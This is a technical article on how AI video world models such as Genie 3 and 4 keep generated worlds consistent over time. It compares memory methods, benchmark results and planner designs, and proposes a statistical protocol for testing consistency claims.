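Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that Genie 2 showed "the first signs of memory and consistency", although its worlds typically degraded after 20 seconds. Genie 3's memory reached back as far as a minute, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter called its consistency "an emergent capability". According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Human Progress, DeepMind says its researchers didn't explicitly program the model to remember what it had generated.

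Given how attention works, a model could plausibly learn to take details from earlier frames without anyone writing a rule for it. Cameras in real video often pan away from something and back again. A model that uses the earlier frames predicts the later ones better, so training strengthens this behaviour.

But the one-minute memory was deliberate. The developers had to decide how much of the past the model could use, and to train it on videos long enough for places to reappear. Midha, Mascorro and colleagues interviewed Parker-Holder and Fruchter shortly after the launch in *Google DeepMind Lead Researchers on Genie 3 & the Future of World-Building* (2025). According to an unsigned summary of that interview, consistency was planned and worked surprisingly well.

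According to the same summary, the one-minute limit comes from the demands of running in real time, and the design has no fundamental limit beyond that. This account is second-hand, but it fits what Parker-Holder said in May 2026 in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, where he called running in real time with long-term memory and high resolution "technically very demanding".

### The cost of using the whole past

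DeepMind hasn't published how many tokens Genie 4 uses, so the following calculation is for an assumed model. Suppose its autoencoder compresses 720p video 8 times in each spatial direction and 4 times in time, and the transformer then groups the result into patches of 2 by 2. Each latent frame has

$$\frac{1280}{8 \times 2} \times \frac{720}{8 \times 2} = 80 \times 45 = 3{,}600 \text{ tokens}$$

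At 24 frames per second, the model produces 6 latent frames, or 21,600 tokens, per second. These assumptions are realistic, since the same calculation gives 1,560 tokens for an 832 × 480 frame, and Zhang and Agrawala give about 1,560 for a 480p frame in several open models.

With full attention, the transformer compares each new token with every token in the context. The table shows the number of comparisons for one attention head and one denoising step per latent frame. A real model has many layers, each with many heads, and usually takes several denoising steps per frame.

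| Length of run | Tokens in the context | Comparisons for the last latent frame | Comparisons for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.3 million | 4.7 billion | 0.84 trillion |
| 2 minutes | 2.6 million | 9.3 billion | 3.4 trillion |

Doubling the length of a run doubles the computation needed for the last frame and quadruples the total. The time available for each frame stays the same, so at the end of the second minute the model still has about 42 milliseconds per video frame, or 167 per latent frame.

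Storage is also a problem, because the transformer's cache has to hold the keys and values of all the old tokens. If the assumed model has 40 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 5,120 two-byte numbers, every token takes up about 0.8 megabytes. After one minute the cache would hold about 1.06 terabytes, enough to fill thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. Chen and colleagues note that faster attention programs help considerably, but that storage and delay still limit how much history a model can use.

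Genie 4 reportedly uses the simplest solution, a rolling window of recent frames. A ten-second window in the assumed model holds 216,000 tokens, so each frame takes about a sixth as much attention computation as it would with a minute of history. But a player who leaves the green door for more than ten seconds can no longer expect to find it again.

### Compressing older frames

Zhang and Agrawala's method, FramePack, keeps old frames but gives them fewer tokens. In its simplest form, the latest frame keeps all its tokens, the one before it gets half as many, the next a quarter, and so on. If $L_f$ is the number of tokens in a full frame, the past never takes up more than

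$$L_f\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots\right) = 2L_f$$

In the assumed model, the context is 7,200 tokens, even after an hour. But the thirteenth latent frame back, which is only about two seconds old, has less than one token for the whole picture.

Some versions of FramePack compress less. One covers 512 latent frames, about 85 seconds in the assumed model, with tokens that each summarise 16 latent frames and about a fourteenth of the picture. Such a token could probably record that there was a row of houses, but not what each door looked like. Moving things lose even more detail, because 16 latent frames last 2.7 seconds. A person can walk almost four metres in that time, and the token would have to combine all the positions along the way.

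The developers can also keep all of the first frame's tokens. This helps the model reproduce the opening scene when the player returns to it, but not a house the player found later.

Zhang and Agrawala measured the quality of FramePack's 30-second videos and how consistent faces were, but didn't test whether the camera could return to a place. Their best versions generated the video backwards, with each new section leading towards a clean frame that already existed. A live world can't do this because the user hasn't yet decided what happens next. Viewers rated the forward versions lower, at 1036 to 1096 on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 1148 to 1239 for the backward ones. *TempoMaster* (2025) reports that FramePack's videos often lack motion.

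### Retrieving frames by camera position

Most old frames are irrelevant at any given moment, so a system can save computation by looking up only the useful ones. Yu and colleagues' Context as Memory does this with the camera's position:

1. It stores every finished frame together with the position and direction of the camera.
2. When the camera moves, it checks which stored views overlap with the new one. It treats each view as a wedge on a map and tests whether the edges of the two wedges cross at a reasonable distance.
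3. From each series of consecutive matching frames it keeps only one, since neighbouring frames look almost the same.
4. It puts up to 19 of these frames into the context along with the latest frame, and generates the next stretch of video.

Yu and colleagues trained the model on 100 long game-engine videos in which the same places appear at different times. They turned the camera away and back, then compared the new frames with the old ones using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely pixels match. A 3-decibel increase means about half the squared error. For a fair comparison, they rebuilt the other methods on the same video model.

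| What the model could use | PSNR on return |
|---|---|
| First frame only | 14.5 dB |
| FramePack-style compression | 15.7 dB |
| Most recent frames only | 15.7 dB |
| First frame and random old frames | 17.1 dB |
| Frames with an overlapping view | 18.1 dB |

Using random old frames worked better than using recent ones, because dozens of consecutive frames contain little more information than a single frame. Choosing frames by camera position cut the squared error by about 43% compared with using only recent frames, but the typical pixel was still off by about 12% of the full brightness range. Some of that error may come from the camera stopping in a slightly different position rather than from forgetting.

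Using more frames also slowed the model. Increasing the context from 1 frame to 20 cut its speed from 1.6 frames per second to 0.97. Increasing it to 30 cut the speed to 0.79, with almost no further gain in memory. The model would have to run about 25 times as fast to reach Genie 4's reported frame rate.

WorldMem, a slightly earlier system, also keeps a bank of past frames and selects from it by camera geometry, according to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025). Yu and colleagues note that its developers had tested it only on Minecraft videos of around 10 seconds, which are too short to show whether the approach works over minutes.

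Retrieval by overlapping views can fail when a wall blocks the view. A camera in the kitchen and one in the bedroom can point at the same spot on the map even though neither can see into the other room. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that connected rooms can cause errors in their method. VMem, described in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), instead records which surfaces each frame showed. This should help because the kitchen frames show only the kitchen side of the wall.

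A system also has to track the camera's position. In Yu and colleagues' system, users specify the camera's path directly, but Genie users press keys. If a locked gate blocks the character and the user keeps pressing forward, a system that counts every key press as a step would wrongly place the camera beyond the gate.

Newer methods let the model learn what to look up. *MemLearner* (2026) argues that fixed rules don't work equally well across scenes, and trains the model to search its past frames. *Compression and Retrieval* (2026) compresses the entire history and uses attention to select what is relevant. This method beat full-context models and explicit retrieval at revisiting scenes. It also worked when the video cut abruptly to another viewpoint, where the model can't just continue from the previous frame.

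A more basic weakness of retrieval is that an old frame can't show what has happened since. Suppose a player lights a tall candle, leaves the room and returns a minute later. The system finds well-matched frames of a tall candle, so the model will probably generate a tall candle, even though it should have burned down a little. If most of the stored frames come from before the player lit it, the candle might be unlit. Better retrieval can make this worse by giving the model stronger evidence for a situation that no longer exists. Yu and colleagues limited their method to static scenes and described dynamic ones as a greater challenge.

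### A memory of fixed size

Instead of storing frames, a model can keep a summary and update it after every frame. State-space models do this, and some video world models use a version called Mamba. In the basic form, the summary $h_n$ depends on the previous summary and the new frame $x_n$:

$$h_n = A\,h_{n-1} + B\,x_n$$

The matrix $A$ determines how much of the old summary remains, and $B$ determines how much of the new frame is added. Each update takes the same amount of computation after an hour as after a second.

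The drawback of this approach is that the model loses detail. If the assumed model updates six times per second and $A$ keeps 99% of a piece of information at each update, less than 3% remains after a minute. If it keeps 99.9%, 70% remains after one minute and 49% after two. Mamba-style models can adjust how much they keep depending on the input, so an important landmark can last longer than an empty wall. But the summary has a fixed size, so if a player keeps discovering new rooms, it eventually can't hold them all.

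*World-T3* (2026) stores its memory in the weights of the network. Some of the weights continue to learn while the world is running, a technique called test-time training. In the usual form of the technique, the program adjusts these weights $W$ slightly after each new observation, so that a cue $k_n$ brings back the matching features $v_n$:

$$W_n = W_{n-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W \lVert f_W(k_n) - v_n \rVert^2$$

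Here $f_W$ is the part of the network that holds the memory, and $\eta$ controls the size of each adjustment. World-T3 reads its memory by camera position, so pointing the camera at the house again should bring back the features of the green door. Its storage and computation per step stay constant no matter how long the run lasts, but as with any memory of fixed size, learning about new places can overwrite what it stored about old ones.

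A fixed-size memory has one theoretical advantage over stored frames. The program updates the memory at every step, so the model could learn to make a candle burn down while it is out of view. That would be difficult to learn, because the training video shows whether the prediction was right only when the camera returns to the candle.

*Memory Tax* (2026) tested several kinds of memory for world models, including stored frames and caches, and concluded that extra memory operations can cause losses that offset their benefits.

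### Longer runs and repeated returns

A model can run for a long time without remembering the places it has shown. With a ten-second window, it can generate video all day and still forget a house ten seconds after the house leaves view. The very long runs that developers now describe are therefore not evidence of long memory. *LongForcing* reached 24 hours, and the paper that introduced LingBot-World-v2 is titled *Infinite worlds with versatile interactions*.

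*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models keep a place the same when the camera returns to it, using videos of about 20 to 35 seconds. The camera walked around a square or turned away and back, up to three times, and software compared each return with the opening view. The table shows six of the models, scored from 0 to 1. Dynamic memory measures whether events continue properly out of view. HY-WorldPlay reconstructs its context from past frames, while LingBot-World relies on a long context.

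| Model | Same person | Same object | Same scene | Dynamic memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Evoke | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| LingBot-World | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| YUME | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

HY-WorldPlay was clearly the best at bringing back people, objects and scenes. It also followed camera-turning instructions most accurately. This helps its score, because if the person or object isn't in view when the camera turns back, the model gets zero even if it would have remembered them.

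A place that stays consistent the first time the camera returns may still change on the second or third return. When the camera turned away and back three times, the average score for objects fell by 0.23 between the first return and the third, and the score for people fell by 0.22. This was partly because the camera became less accurate with every turn, but scores also fell in the scenes where it had left and returned properly. Each return produces a slightly wrong copy of the place, and the next return can draw on that copy as well as on the original.

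Zhou and colleagues also gave LingBot-World-v2 three different kinds of context, without retraining it.

| Context | Same person | Same object | Same scene | Event progress on return | Time per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 322 s |
| Recent frames and matching old ones | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 263 s |
| Recent frames only | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 260 s |

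This is some of the best evidence that limited context causes forgetting, because the model was the same each time. When it had only recent frames, it remembered people, objects and scenes much less well. Bringing back old frames with a matching view recovered most of the loss and took about 1% longer. Even with the entire history available, its memory was far from perfect, so the model must also have failed to use some of the information it had.

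### Things that change out of view

The heise online report *Genie 3: Google's "world model" builds interactive environments* notes that GameNGen, the DOOM model, forgot where enemies were within seconds after they left the view. A good memory of old frames would only partly solve this, because the enemies would have kept moving and the model would also have to predict where they should be now.

WorldMemBench tests this with 60 events that begin in view and should continue while the camera is turned away. For example, a bath that is filling when the camera turns away should be fuller when the camera returns. A language model answers eight questions about each video, such as whether the event has progressed. On 50 videos, its overall scores agreed fairly well with human judgments (rank correlation 0.73).

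HY-WorldPlay's low dynamic score doesn't mean that it forgets events. It started only 31.7% of them, and whenever an event failed to start, all eight answers counted as wrong. Dividing its overall score by this share gives

$$\frac{0.294}{0.317} \approx 0.93$$

When an event did begin, HY-WorldPlay got about 93% of the answers right. Those events may have been the easy ones, but its main problem seems to be that too little happens. Zhou and colleagues cite two other benchmarks, MBench and STEVO-Bench, on which models with strong spatial consistency also tended to keep scenes static, and a static scene is easier to remember.

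LingBot-World had the best dynamic score but often brought back people and objects incorrectly. Qiuyu Wang, Yujun Shen and Hao Ouyang worked on both the benchmark and LingBot-World, so an independent test of that score would be useful. The benchmark ranks HY-WorldPlay first on every measure of static memory, so its results don't all favour LingBot-World.

Retrieving old frames slightly improved LingBot-World-v2's handling of events, even though the frames were out of date. An old frame of a filling bath shows the tub, the tap and the earlier water level, which gives the model a starting point, but it still has to estimate how much water has run in since.

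For some changes, the model only has to remember that they happened. Chen and colleagues give the example of a door that someone opened earlier. If the model no longer has access to that action or its result, the door may be closed again when the player returns.

Typed changes could be easier to keep than video because text takes up less space. An instruction to make a bridge collapse might need 20 tokens, whereas one second of video in the assumed model takes 21,600. A model could therefore keep every instruction for the whole session and retain the fact that the bridge is down, but lose the positions of the fallen pieces.

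## Can a planner or a stored scene hold the world together?

Throughout a session, a language model could keep a written record of what has happened in a generated world. Genie 4 works with Google's Gemini models, which plan events and monitor the video to check that each one happens. This should help with the order of events and with facts that fit into a sentence, but a sentence can't record exactly what a room looks like. Game engines and other systems that store a 3D scene can show the same room again after any length of time, but they make it much harder for the room to change in ways nobody prepared for.

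### Gemini's part in Genie 4

虎嗅网 reported that DeepMind's researchers describe Genie 4 as a "hybrid world model", in which a language model works with a diffusion model. This suggests that Genie 4 still generates its frames by diffusion, as Genie 2 did.

Gemini Omni, the model that "anchors" appearance and behaviour, is a video generator that Google introduced in May 2026. It may have guided Genie 4's training, much as a large video model guides a smaller one in Self Forcing. This kind of guidance would make the video more realistic, but wouldn't necessarily keep it consistent with the world the user started in. A kitchen whose white cupboards turned blue while out of view would still look just as realistic.

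Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model designed to be cheap to run, does the planning. According to the launch post by Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, quoted in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026), Gemini splits a goal into steps, reviews incoming frames to "verify that each step succeeded", and revises the plan if the world changes or the user intervenes.

Deutscher also writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash makes the frames consistent with one another. That goes further than the quoted passage, which is about whether events happen. A check that a fire has started can pass even if the stove has changed colour. DeepMind is more cautious on its product page, where it writes that Gemini models provide reasoning to "help maintain a simulation's coherence and continuity".

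Research engineer Hang Qi said in an interview cited by 虎嗅网 that one model generates the sound and video together, but that Gemini also helps with conversation when a response depends on understanding the situation. For example, Gemini might help answer a user who asks a passenger why the train is late.

### A fire in the kitchen

虎嗅网 uses a stove fire to illustrate the need for a planner. Smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should start and people should react. A frame-by-frame model might never get that far, because a burning pan will almost certainly still be burning a twenty-fourth of a second later. The model could keep generating flames until the session ends, and each frame would be a reasonable continuation of the last.

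With the planner, the scene might go like this:

1. The user types that the stove catches fire. Gemini splits this into five steps: flames rise from a pan, smoke collects under the ceiling, the sprinklers start, the cook backs away, and the water puts out the fire.
2. Gemini passes the first step to Genie 4, which generates the next stretch of video.
3. Gemini looks at the new frames. If it finds flames, it passes on the second step. If the pan is only steaming, it repeats the first step or words it differently.
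4. Before the sprinklers start, the user types that the cook puts a lid on the pan. Gemini drops the sprinklers from the plan and asks for the smoke to clear.

Checking could make a chain of events much more reliable. Suppose each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening when Gemini asks for it. Without checks, the chance that all five happen is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If Gemini notices every failure and tries once more, each step has a 99% chance and the whole chain about 95%. If it notices only 80% of failures, the chance for the chain is

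$$(0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9)^5 \approx 0.87$$

Gemini could also detect a failure that hasn't happened. If smoke hides sprinklers that are already running and Gemini classifies them as off, it will repeat the request, and a second set might appear.

These percentages are hypothetical. The product page has no comparison of Genie 4 with and without Gemini, so the following assessment of what a planner can fix is inferred from how the loop works.

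### The robot that plays checkers

In DeepMind's demonstration with the robot Apollo, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, acts as the planner and writes captions for Genie 4. Deutscher says it can turn a short request, such as a robot arm soldering two car parts together, into dozens of prompts of several sentences each, and that using more prompts and making them more precise improves the video.

Each caption has to change the right things and nothing else. 雷峰网 points out that when a caption has Apollo move a piece, the arm and that piece should move while the other pieces stay still. The hand also has to continue from its current grip. The caption doesn't specify any of this frame by frame, so Genie 4 still has to determine it.

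Checkers suits this method because a position is easy to write down. On a standard board, the pieces use only 32 squares. Each square is empty or holds an ordinary piece or a king of either colour, so a string of 32 characters can describe the position. A planner could repeat that string in every caption.

雷峰网 suggests using a separate program to check the moves against the rules. If Genie 4 moved a piece but left a copy on the old square, the program would count one piece too many. But the program would have to read the position from the generated video, so it couldn't check squares hidden by the robot's hand, and it would give the wrong answer if it misread a piece.

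The captions can also make the planner's checks too easy to pass. As in the pipette example, Genie 4 may show the success that a caption describes even when the arm's movement should have missed the piece. Gemini then finds the piece on the right square and counts the step as a success. 雷峰网 calls this a self-confirming loop.

### Facts that fit in a sentence

A planner's notes, like typed instructions, could outlast the video model's memory. If the user returns to the kitchen after the frames that show it have left the context, Gemini could still prompt Genie 4 to show the burnt stove and wet floor. DeepMind doesn't say whether Gemini keeps such notes, or for how long.

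Genie 4 does seem to benefit from having details written in the prompt. According to the product page, signs and other text in a world are often legible only if the user included the words in the description. If the prompt gives a station's name, the model can copy it whenever the sign comes into view.

But Genie 4 doesn't always follow the prompt. In one demonstration, a motorcyclist seemed to gain a helmet, though Popular AI pointed out that the prompt says he "wears no helmet". The prompt for the dragon ride asks for one huge castle, but viewers reported that a second one appeared as the camera moved. 虎嗅网 describes a video on X in which a user typed that a porcupine walks past a tea table, and a row of porcupines walked by.

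These reports cover a few clips, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen. But a model could catch all three by comparing the video with the text. It isn't clear whether Gemini missed them or wasn't checking for them.

A written record can also conflict with the picture. 雷峰网 gives the example of a door that is closed in the record but open when the model generates it again. Genie 4 may have made a mistake, or someone may have opened the door before the record could be updated. If Gemini goes by the picture, a mistake by Genie 4 is accepted as fact. If it goes by the record, it might shut a door that the user has just opened.

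### Too much detail, too little time

Even a long description leaves most of a picture's details unspecified. Describing each of 30 passengers on the railway platform in 50 words would take 1,500 words, and many different faces would still fit each description. The grain of a table or the exact curve of a corridor is just as hard to put into words. One of DeepMind's prompts asks for a salon filled with thousands of porcelain animals. Gemini could note that the room contains peacocks, dogs and cats, but it couldn't practically describe the position and glaze of every one.

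Some errors also happen too quickly for a planner to prevent. If $\tau$ is the time between checks, $r$ the time Gemini needs to judge the frames, and $d$ the delay before a new instruction takes effect, an error can last for as long as

$$t_{\max} = \tau + r + d$$

even if Gemini recognises it at the first check. DeepMind hasn't published these times. A change typed by a user takes one to two seconds to appear. If Gemini's instructions take as long, and Gemini checks every two seconds and needs one second to reach a judgment, an error can last four to five seconds, or 96 to 120 frames. A passenger who walks behind a pillar is hidden for only about 10 frames, so he could come out as someone else long before Gemini can respond. By then, the wrong man is in many of the frames that Genie 4 uses as context.

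Late instructions can cause new mistakes. In an example from 雷峰网, Gemini detects a motorcycle approaching a red light and instructs it to slow down, but the world keeps moving while Gemini processes the scene. At 50 km/h, the motorcycle covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so it might stop in the middle of the junction. 雷峰网 suggests labelling each instruction with the time of the observation and the conditions under which it still applies, so that the system can discard it if it arrives too late. Genie 4 could instead wait for Gemini before generating more frames, but then the world would no longer run in real time.

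Frequent corrections might even increase drift. Each one is a text edit to a running world, and DeepMind warns that drift becomes more noticeable after several complex edits. Deutscher reports that detailed prompts improve the video, but a caption might make a robot's next movement clearer while the table behind it slowly changes.

### Storing the scene

A game engine stores a door's state, so a locked door stays locked until something in the game changes it, as Popular AI notes. The engine doesn't need a planner to do this.

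Gaussian splatting stores the appearance of a scene as a large number of soft-edged, coloured blobs, often more than a million. Each blob has a fixed position, size, orientation and opacity. To draw a pixel, the program goes through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back and blends their colours:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ as seen from the camera, $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel, and the product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front of it. The formula doesn't include any earlier frame, so an error in one frame can't pass to the next. A camera that returns to exactly the same place will show the same picture, however long it has been away.

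The storage doesn't grow with time either. In the standard version, each blob takes 59 numbers, so a million blobs take 236 megabytes at four bytes per number. The cache of the frame-by-frame model assumed earlier grows by more than that in a fiftieth of a second.

World Labs, a company founded by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Marble in November 2025. It generates stored scenes from text, images or video, which users can export as Gaussian splats or as meshes, the networks of triangles that game engines use for surfaces. In September 2026, AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion, 虎嗅网 reported.

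World Labs also made RTFM, which is closer to Genie because it generates each frame with a neural network and has no explicit 3D scene. Like Context as Memory, it looks up saved frames by camera position, so its worlds can last as long as the saved frames do. However, the network still has to redraw each place correctly.

Storing a scene doesn't correct its errors. If Marble generates a chair with five legs, the chair will have five legs on every visit. The scene also has edges, and a user who walks beyond them will find nothing there unless the system generates more.

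### The case for generating frames

DeepMind's main argument for frame-by-frame generation, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter made for Genie 3, is that more can happen in a generated world than in a stored scene. Google's *Ask a Techspert* gives the examples of a mirror, light reflecting from a wooden floor, spilled water, and a ball that rolls when someone bumps into it. Genie generates all of them with "no game engine running in the background".

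The kitchen fire shows how difficult this is for a stored scene. Ordinary Gaussian splats don't move, so another program would have to animate the flames and smoke. The splats' colours also include the light that was in the room when the system created them. A fire should throw a flickering orange light on the tiles, but the stored tiles would keep their original colours unless a program recalculated them. Editing is also awkward, because removing a table leaves a hole if no picture showed the floor under it.

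Game engines handle light and movement much better because they store materials, lamps and separate objects. But a developer has to prepare everything that can happen in advance. In the tea-table video, a few typed instructions were enough to make a mouse grow wings, fly and land on a coffee cup.

This is a good argument for generating the mouse but a weaker one for generating the walls, because walls usually only have to stay in place, and a stored scene is very good at keeping them there.

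### Using both

A system can store a scene's geometry and let a video model generate the rest. GEN3C, which Ren, Shen and colleagues at Nvidia presented in 2025, estimates how far each pixel in a picture is from the camera and uses these distances to turn the pixels into points in space. When the camera moves, the system draws the stored points from the new position. This leaves gaps where the camera sees areas the points don't cover, and the video model fills them in, using the partial picture as a guide.

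The method depends on accurate distance estimates. If a cupboard is 4 metres away and the system places it at 4.2, the user can't see the mistake from the original position, but from the side the cupboard is 20 centimetres out of place. Errors in tracking the camera could also put new points in the wrong place.

Moving things are harder to store. A passenger's points would remain on the platform after he boarded the train, and the video model might draw him there again. The system could store only stationary things, but it would still rely on the video model to keep people consistent.

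Google has used stored images with Genie in a more limited way. Since May 2026, Genie 3 users have been able to start from a real place in Street View, heise online reported. The model generates the world starting from the photographs, so the first view can be accurate, but the next street may not match the real one. The product page still lists real places among Genie 4's limitations.

A system could also combine stored walls with a written record of events. 雷峰网 proposes a similar split of memory, with recent video for people's posture and movement and a compact long-term record of objects and what has happened to them. In the kitchen, the video model could use a written record that the stove has burnt out to darken the tiles that the stored scene still shows as clean. The system would need a rule for which source to follow, because the stored scene has the tiles in the right place but in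 their old colour.

DeepMind hasn't disclosed whether Genie 4 keeps any structured record of this kind. Information about objects might exist only inside the network, mixed in with the picture. Popular AI cautions that the changing towers and helmets don't prove that Genie 4 lacks an internal map of its worlds, since a model could have one but use it unreliably.

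## How could the consistency claim be checked?

Anyone with access to Genie 4 could test how consistent its worlds stay by looking at an object, moving away, coming back to see whether it has changed, and repeating this in a few dozen runs. A basic version of this test would cost about $300, but nobody seems to have published one. The outside evidence on Genie 4 consists mostly of mistakes that viewers spotted in short videos. Researchers have built benchmarks for this kind of consistency and run at least two of them on Genie 3, but apparently none on Genie 4.

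### What viewers and testers noticed

According to Popular AI, the reports of a second castle, a tower that changed shape and a motorcyclist's new helmet come from users of the discussion site Hacker News who went through DeepMind's launch footage.

The castle is the weakest of the three. According to the prompt, the dragon flies at 140 km/h, so it covers almost 400 metres in ten seconds. A second castle could come into view over that distance without the world having changed. That would not match the prompt, which mentions one castle, but the world would be inconsistent only if the spot where the second castle appeared had been empty before.

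The helmet is harder to explain away, because a helmet can't appear on someone's head by itself. The prompt gives the female passenger an open-face helmet, so the model may have mixed up the two riders.

Tim Simmons of *Theoretically Media* got early access to Genie 4 and made a video exploring its scale, consistency and interaction limits, but the video is a demonstration rather than a controlled test. No detailed independent test seems to have appeared since subscribers got access on 18 November.

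The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, from January 2026, gives a more detailed account of Genie 3. In one of Google's ready-made worlds, a blue ball rolls through a white landscape and leaves a trail of paint. Google Labs describes it as "testing Genie's memory of your actions". Sometimes a streak was missing where the reporter had already rolled, and sometimes the ball stopped leaving paint altogether. Only the missing streaks are a memory failure, because when the ball stops painting, the model has stopped following a rule of the world and there is no streak to remember.

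In another world, part of a racetrack turned into grass near the end of the session. In an imitation of a Zelda game, a second copy of the hero, Link, appeared briefly.

All this happened in 60-second sessions. If Genie 3's memory reaches back a minute, as DeepMind says it can, the model still had access to the frames that showed the missing paint and must have failed to use them properly. A longer memory window alone therefore wouldn't have fixed the problem.

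### How much these reports count for

Posts about broken worlds don't show how often worlds break, because people are more likely to post about a tower that changes shape than one that stays the same. If 1,000 people each explored five worlds and only 1% of the worlds broke, there would still be 50 broken worlds to post about.

Mistakes in the launch footage are slightly stronger evidence, because DeepMind chose the clips and presumably left out its worst ones. DeepMind's product page lists the prompts for 18 worlds, and viewers reported mistakes in at least two of them, the dragon ride and the motorcycle. This suggests such mistakes weren't extremely rare in October. But the viewers saw shortened clips and didn't check every clip by the same standard.

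Developers' own examples have the opposite bias. *AlayaWorld*, for instance, shows places before the camera leaves and after it returns. The places look the same in AlayaWorld's pictures but different in those from competing models. Without scores, readers can't tell how typical the pictures are.

### Leaving an object and coming back

Popular AI suggests placing an object behind a wall, moving away, and then returning to check whether the same object is still in the same place. A tester could use this to measure consistency with little more than screenshots and a stopwatch.

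The test object needs details that the prompt doesn't mention. If the prompt describes a red suitcase with three stickers, the model can recreate the suitcase from the text even when it no longer has the earlier images. A better test starts from an image of the suitcase next to a bench, with only "a quiet town square" as the prompt.

Each run then has four steps:

1. Look at the suitcase for five seconds and take a screenshot.
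2. Turn away until the suitcase is completely out of view, and explore the rest of the square.
3. Turn back after 10, 30, 60 or 90 seconds.
4. Take another screenshot and score presence, place and identity.

A run passes on presence if any suitcase appears, on place if the suitcase is at the same end of the bench, and on identity if its colour, shape and stickers match the first screenshot. A suitcase of the wrong colour in the right place would pass on presence and place but fail on identity. If the controls stop responding before the camera turns back, the tester should repeat the run and report how often this happened.

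Each absence needs a new run, because every return shows the model the suitcase again. With five seconds of viewing before and after, a 90-second absence takes 100 seconds, which fits into the 120-second session that developers get. A 60-second session is long enough only for the 10-second and 30-second absences.

The tester will probably know what result to expect, so a second person should compare the screenshots without knowing how long the camera was away. The tester can mix in some pairs that show different suitcases. If the second person accepts those as matches, their standard is too loose.

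A failure after 90 seconds could come from drift rather than forgetting. To separate the two, the tester can keep the suitcase in view for 85 seconds, turn away for only 10, and look again. If the suitcase changes while in view, the cause is drift. If it stays the same throughout this test but changes after the 90-second absence, the cause is probably forgetting.

The model may also reproduce the opening image more reliably than later scenes, because some models keep their first frames in the context permanently. The tester should therefore repeat the test with something the model generated later, such as a shop window around the corner.

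Another set of runs should include text edits. While the suitcase is out of view, the tester could type that it starts to rain. Some runs could have one such edit and others three. The suitcase might then be wet, but it should still have the same stickers.

A test with a moving object needs one that follows a predictable path, such as a toy train on a circular track. If a lap takes 12 seconds and the camera is away for 30, the train should have made two and a half laps and be on the opposite side of the track from where it was last seen. If the tester accepts an error of up to an eighth of a lap in either direction, a train in a random position would pass a quarter of the time, so a single success is weak evidence of consistency.

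### Timing the first break

Other runs can measure how long a world stays consistent while the user explores freely. The tester records when the first visible break occurs, such as a building changing shape, and plots the share of runs still intact at each moment. The suitcase runs need a separate graph because nobody can see when the model lost an object that was out of view. That graph can plot the share of successful returns against how long the object was out of view.

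If the session limit stops a run before anything breaks, the run is unfinished, not a success. A world that was intact at 120 seconds might have broken a second later or lasted an hour. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated share of worlds that last beyond time $t$, $d_i$ is the number that break at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still running and intact just before $t_i$. A run that stops before its world breaks counts in $n_i$ until it stops.

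Suppose a tester starts ten runs. One world breaks at 40 seconds, and four runs end at 60 seconds because the connection fails. Of the remaining five, one breaks at 70 seconds, another at 100, and three reach the limit of 120. The estimated share that lasts 120 seconds is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right) = 0.54$$

Counting the four interrupted runs as successes would give 70%, and counting them as failures would give 30%. The estimate of 54% is valid only if the interruptions were unrelated to the state of the generated world. A tester who quits because the walls have started to look strange should record a break in consistency.

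The graph has to stop at the session limit. If 80% of runs are still intact at a 120-second limit, the tester can't calculate the average time to a break or tell how many worlds would last three minutes.

This method could also test whether Genie 4 stays consistent for twice as long as Genie 3. The tester would use the same scenes and movements for both models and find the time by which 10% of each model's worlds have broken. Times of 40 seconds for Genie 3 and 80 seconds for Genie 4, for example, would support the claim, whatever the session limits were.

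### How many runs are enough?

To be 95% confident that at least 90% of runs hold, a tester needs 29 runs without a single failure. If the true success rate were only 90%, the chance of $n$ successes in a row would be $0.9^n$. The tester needs enough runs to push this below 5%:

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

With 29 runs, the chance is 4.7%. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 46 runs. Either way, the tester has to fix the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance.

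This is a strict test. A model that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of completing 29 runs without a failure, and even a 99% success rate gives only a 75% chance. A single failure therefore doesn't show that the model's success rate is below 90%.

If all 29 runs use the same town square, the result applies only to that square. Using 29 different scenes would give a better idea of how Genie 4 performs in general, as long as the tester doesn't pick only easy ones.

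At $6.05 a minute, 29 runs with a 90-second absence cost about $292, and testing all four absence lengths costs about $673. Repeating those tests with and without text edits, and with still and moving objects, would take 464 runs and cost roughly $2,700. A research group could afford that, but it is probably too much for someone who is just curious.

### Benchmarks for memory

Researchers have started running similar tests on a larger scale. WorldScore, from 2025, has 3,000 test cases, but its videos last 10 seconds at most and the camera doesn't return to earlier places. Newer benchmarks use longer runs. The table is based mainly on a comparison in *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

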